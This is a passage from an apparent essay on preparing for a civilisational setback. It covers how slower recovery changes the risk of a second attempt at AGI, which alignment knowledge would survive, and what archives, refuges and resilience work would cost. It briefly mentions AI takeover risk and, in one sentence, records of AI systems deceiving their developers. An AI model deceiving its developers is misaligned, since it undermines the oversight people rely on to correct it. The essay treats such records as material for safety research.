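| The next, if progress is equally easy | 89% | 63% |
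| The next, if progress takes 1.4 times as long | 84% | 52% |
| The next, if progress takes 4 times as long | 62% | 16% |
| The next, if progress takes 16 times as long | 15% | Almost 0% |

In the second column, the chance drops from 80% to 52% if progress takes 1.4 times as long. Having to live through the first 80 years again accounts for 17 points of that 28-point drop, and scarcity accounts for the other 11. If progress takes 4 or 16 times as long, scarcity accounts for most of the drop.

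Nobody knows which row is realistic. Arepo considers the slowdown extremely hard to estimate, even to within orders of magnitude. Fossil fuels would mostly be gone, but Rodriguez and Shulman have suggested that survivors might find it as easy to develop as we did, because so much refined material would be left behind. Arepo answers that much of the metal would corrode within perhaps 500 years, so this material would help only if recovery were quick. Rodriguez's best-guess range includes recoveries that are quick enough and others that are far too slow.

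A failure in the model is another collapse, after which people can try again, so these percentages are not estimates of AI risk. The model also applies a risk to each year, so slower progress always increases the total risk. That makes sense for nuclear war, which could happen in any year. The risk of AI takeover depends more on how well prepared people are when they build AGI, and if scarce energy and metals slowed chip production, safety researchers might have more time.

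The essay simplifies an earlier set of models that also allowed for small setbacks. For example, if the yearly risk of collapse is 0.2%, a depression that delays progress by ten years lowers the chance of avoiding collapse by about 2%. If a collapse would reduce the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression lowers the future's expected value by about 0.4%. That loss is small compared with the loss from extinction, but depressions are much more common.

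### What safety knowledge would survive?

Davidson objected that a second attempt would be much easier if people still knew how to align AI. MacAskill thinks that by default they would lose nearly all of this knowledge. Most of it exists only as digital files, which do not last long without power and maintenance.

| Storage | How long it might last unattended | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
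| Solid-state drive | A few years before data loss may begin | A working computer |
| Hard drive | Decades, though the moving parts may fail | A working computer and perhaps a specialist repair |
| Acid-free paper or microfilm | Centuries in decent conditions | Eyesight, or a magnifying lens for microfilm |
| Archival film with coded data | 500 to 2,000 years, by its makers' estimates | A way to scan and decode it |

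Old machines would be little help, because capacitors dry out, solder joints crack, and some high-end systems will not run unless they can contact the manufacturer's servers. Even with intact files, survivors would have to rebuild much of the computer industry before they could run an old aligned AI again.

MacAskill also worries about losing tacit skill that few people have, such as knowing which training methods work in practice and how to interpret strange behaviour in a model. If there were 1,000 such experts and a catastrophe killed 99% of humanity, about ten would be left, and they would be busy finding food. Physical examples do not always make up for lost skill. People in the Torres Islands of the South Pacific forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and builders went without Roman concrete for well over a thousand years even though the Pantheon still stood in Rome.

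Several commenters were more hopeful. One argued that a file can outlast any device, as genes outlast bodies, because copying it takes almost no effort. Another thought that the most important ideas about AI would fit into a small book, though putting them into practice would take a lot of work. Davidson suggested that survivors might keep a superintelligent AI running on existing hardware for the first couple of decades and use its advice to preserve it for longer.

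Later generations would also have strong reasons to search. Historians would be fascinated, and investors could get rich by learning which technologies had worked. A society close to building AGI would have the equipment to read old drives, if anything remained on them.

Which side is right depends mostly on how long the interruption lasts. If some regions keep their electricity, or get it back within a decade or two, copying could save almost everything. If nobody can make a computer for 300 years, all the copies on drives will probably fail, however many there are, and only paper, film or metal will be left. In either case, tacit skill would be lost within a lifetime unless people kept practising it.

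### Keeping, rediscovering and half-keeping

Even if survivors lost today's alignment knowledge, Salib thought they might rediscover it as they learned to build advanced AI. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want, helps to make AI both capable and well behaved. A civilisation that reinvented it to make AI more capable would also have it as a tool for alignment. Salib noted that nobody yet knows whether today's alignment methods will work on superintelligence.

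If the work that makes AI more capable or profitable also solves alignment, a second attempt might be fairly safe even after a total loss of records. If alignment needs separate work that does neither, people could easily build AGI before doing that work. Archives are therefore most useful if alignment needs this separate work.

The survivors could also remember how to build AI but forget how to align it, or the reverse. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, suggested comparing how much people forget about each. Forgetting everything about alignment while remembering how to build highly capable AI would be worse than forgetting both.

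He then wondered whether the opposite might be true. If a shortage of computing power holds a recovering civilisation back, people who remember how to build AI could train small models and study them for decades before anyone had enough chips for a dangerous one. If they have plenty of chips and lack only the methods, they could build AGI from an old textbook before safety research had begun. After a collapse that destroyed the chip factories, the shortage of computing power seems more likely.

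An archive of all safety papers would also explain a good deal about building AI, and the safety knowledge can't be cleanly separated from the rest. A donor who worries about this could prioritize material that is useful mainly for caution, such as records of AI systems deceiving their developers, methods for testing models, and an honest account of which safety measures failed.

### What a donor can buy now

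Printing research on paper is the cheapest way to start. One archivist found that the plain text of every post on the Effective Altruism Forum came to about 100 megabytes, or roughly 33,000 printed pages. At 10 cents a page, 300 sets would cost about $1 million, plus storage. Printing only the most important work would cost far less. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* noted that the AI research group EleutherAI was already assembling a dataset of alignment research, so much of the collecting may be done.

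General knowledge, such as physics and medicine, needs less help to survive than alignment research does, because it is already in libraries and most alignment research is not. Shortly after the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian about burying microfilm copies of the record of civilisation around the country. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped it, partly because news of it might cause panic and partly because libraries in university towns would probably survive a nuclear war anyway. The world now has about 2.6 million libraries, some 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies.

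The fixed-difficulty example gives a rough idea of what an alignment archive could be worth. Suppose an archive raised the amount of work behind a second attempt from a tenth of ours to half, cutting that attempt's risk from 28% to 8%. If the chance of a setback after AGI is 0.7%, the lower of the two earlier estimates, the archive would reduce total existential risk by 0.12 percentage points. In the same example, the field could achieve that reduction by doing 1.1% more safety work before the first attempt. If the field spends $500 million a year for seven years, the extra work would cost about $40 million. An archive with a one-in-ten chance of making this difference would be worth about $4 million, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance about $400,000.

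However, an archive printed today would leave out the most valuable part. If people succeed in aligning superintelligence, the methods that worked may date from the last few years before that success, or even from afterwards. One commenter on MacAskill's draft suggested keeping a yearly record of the most important safety papers. A donor could set aside a small sum for annual updates and a final edition after the first success, which is one modest reason to keep some money until then.

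Film holds much more data than paper. The Arctic World Archive in Norway stores data as printed codes on film, with ordinary text explaining how to decode them. Nickel plates engraved with tiny text are another option. But the market for such products is small because companies find it cheaper to keep copying files onto new hard drives, and at least one maker of long-lasting discs has gone bankrupt, so a donor should not rely on a single supplier. Van der Merwe and Stafforini also describe a proposal to keep a continuously updated backup on the Moon, which would be safe from a war on Earth but useless to survivors who had lost the means to receive it.

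Refuges of the kind MacAskill suggests could preserve skills that archives cannot. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* proposes refuges where researchers could spend their lives advancing alignment research while progress on AI capabilities stopped elsewhere. One reader replied that keeping experts alive might matter as much as archiving their papers, because newcomers may not be able to learn the experts' intuitions from a text.

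A refuge costs much more than a library. With 50 residents at an illustrative $100,000 each per year, it would need $5 million a year, the entire 5% return on a $100 million fund. That income would stop after a setback, and the residents would have to live off their stores and whatever they could grow. Researchers there could work on theory but might have few computers to test it on. One commenter on resilience work pointed out that a world without industry could not support many researchers, and that they would be "doing math on paper".

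Money can also help ordinary people keep eating and making things. Researchers could test ways to grow food in a nuclear winter, and engineers could work out how to restore basic industry without electricity or global trade. Some of this requires little equipment. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. During the world wars, Europeans ran cars on gas made from wood.

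Another commenter proposed a lower limit for the budget. If society is willing to spend $3 billion on AI safety, it must value saving the world at $3 billion or more, so anything with a 1% chance of saving it is worth at least $30 million. The commenter thought that preparing for a global loss of industry deserved at least this much. The rule is sound, but it is in doubt whether such preparation has a 1% chance of saving the world, especially if a setback after AGI is itself less than 1% likely.

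The stronger argument for this kind of resilience is that it can stop a catastrophe from becoming a setback. The 0.7% estimate assumes that one in ten catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would set technology back by a century. If better preparation reduced that to one in twenty, the chance of a setback would fall by half, as it would if the danger of nuclear war and pandemics were halved. Survivors would also have more food, which would be a benefit whether or not anyone built AGI again.
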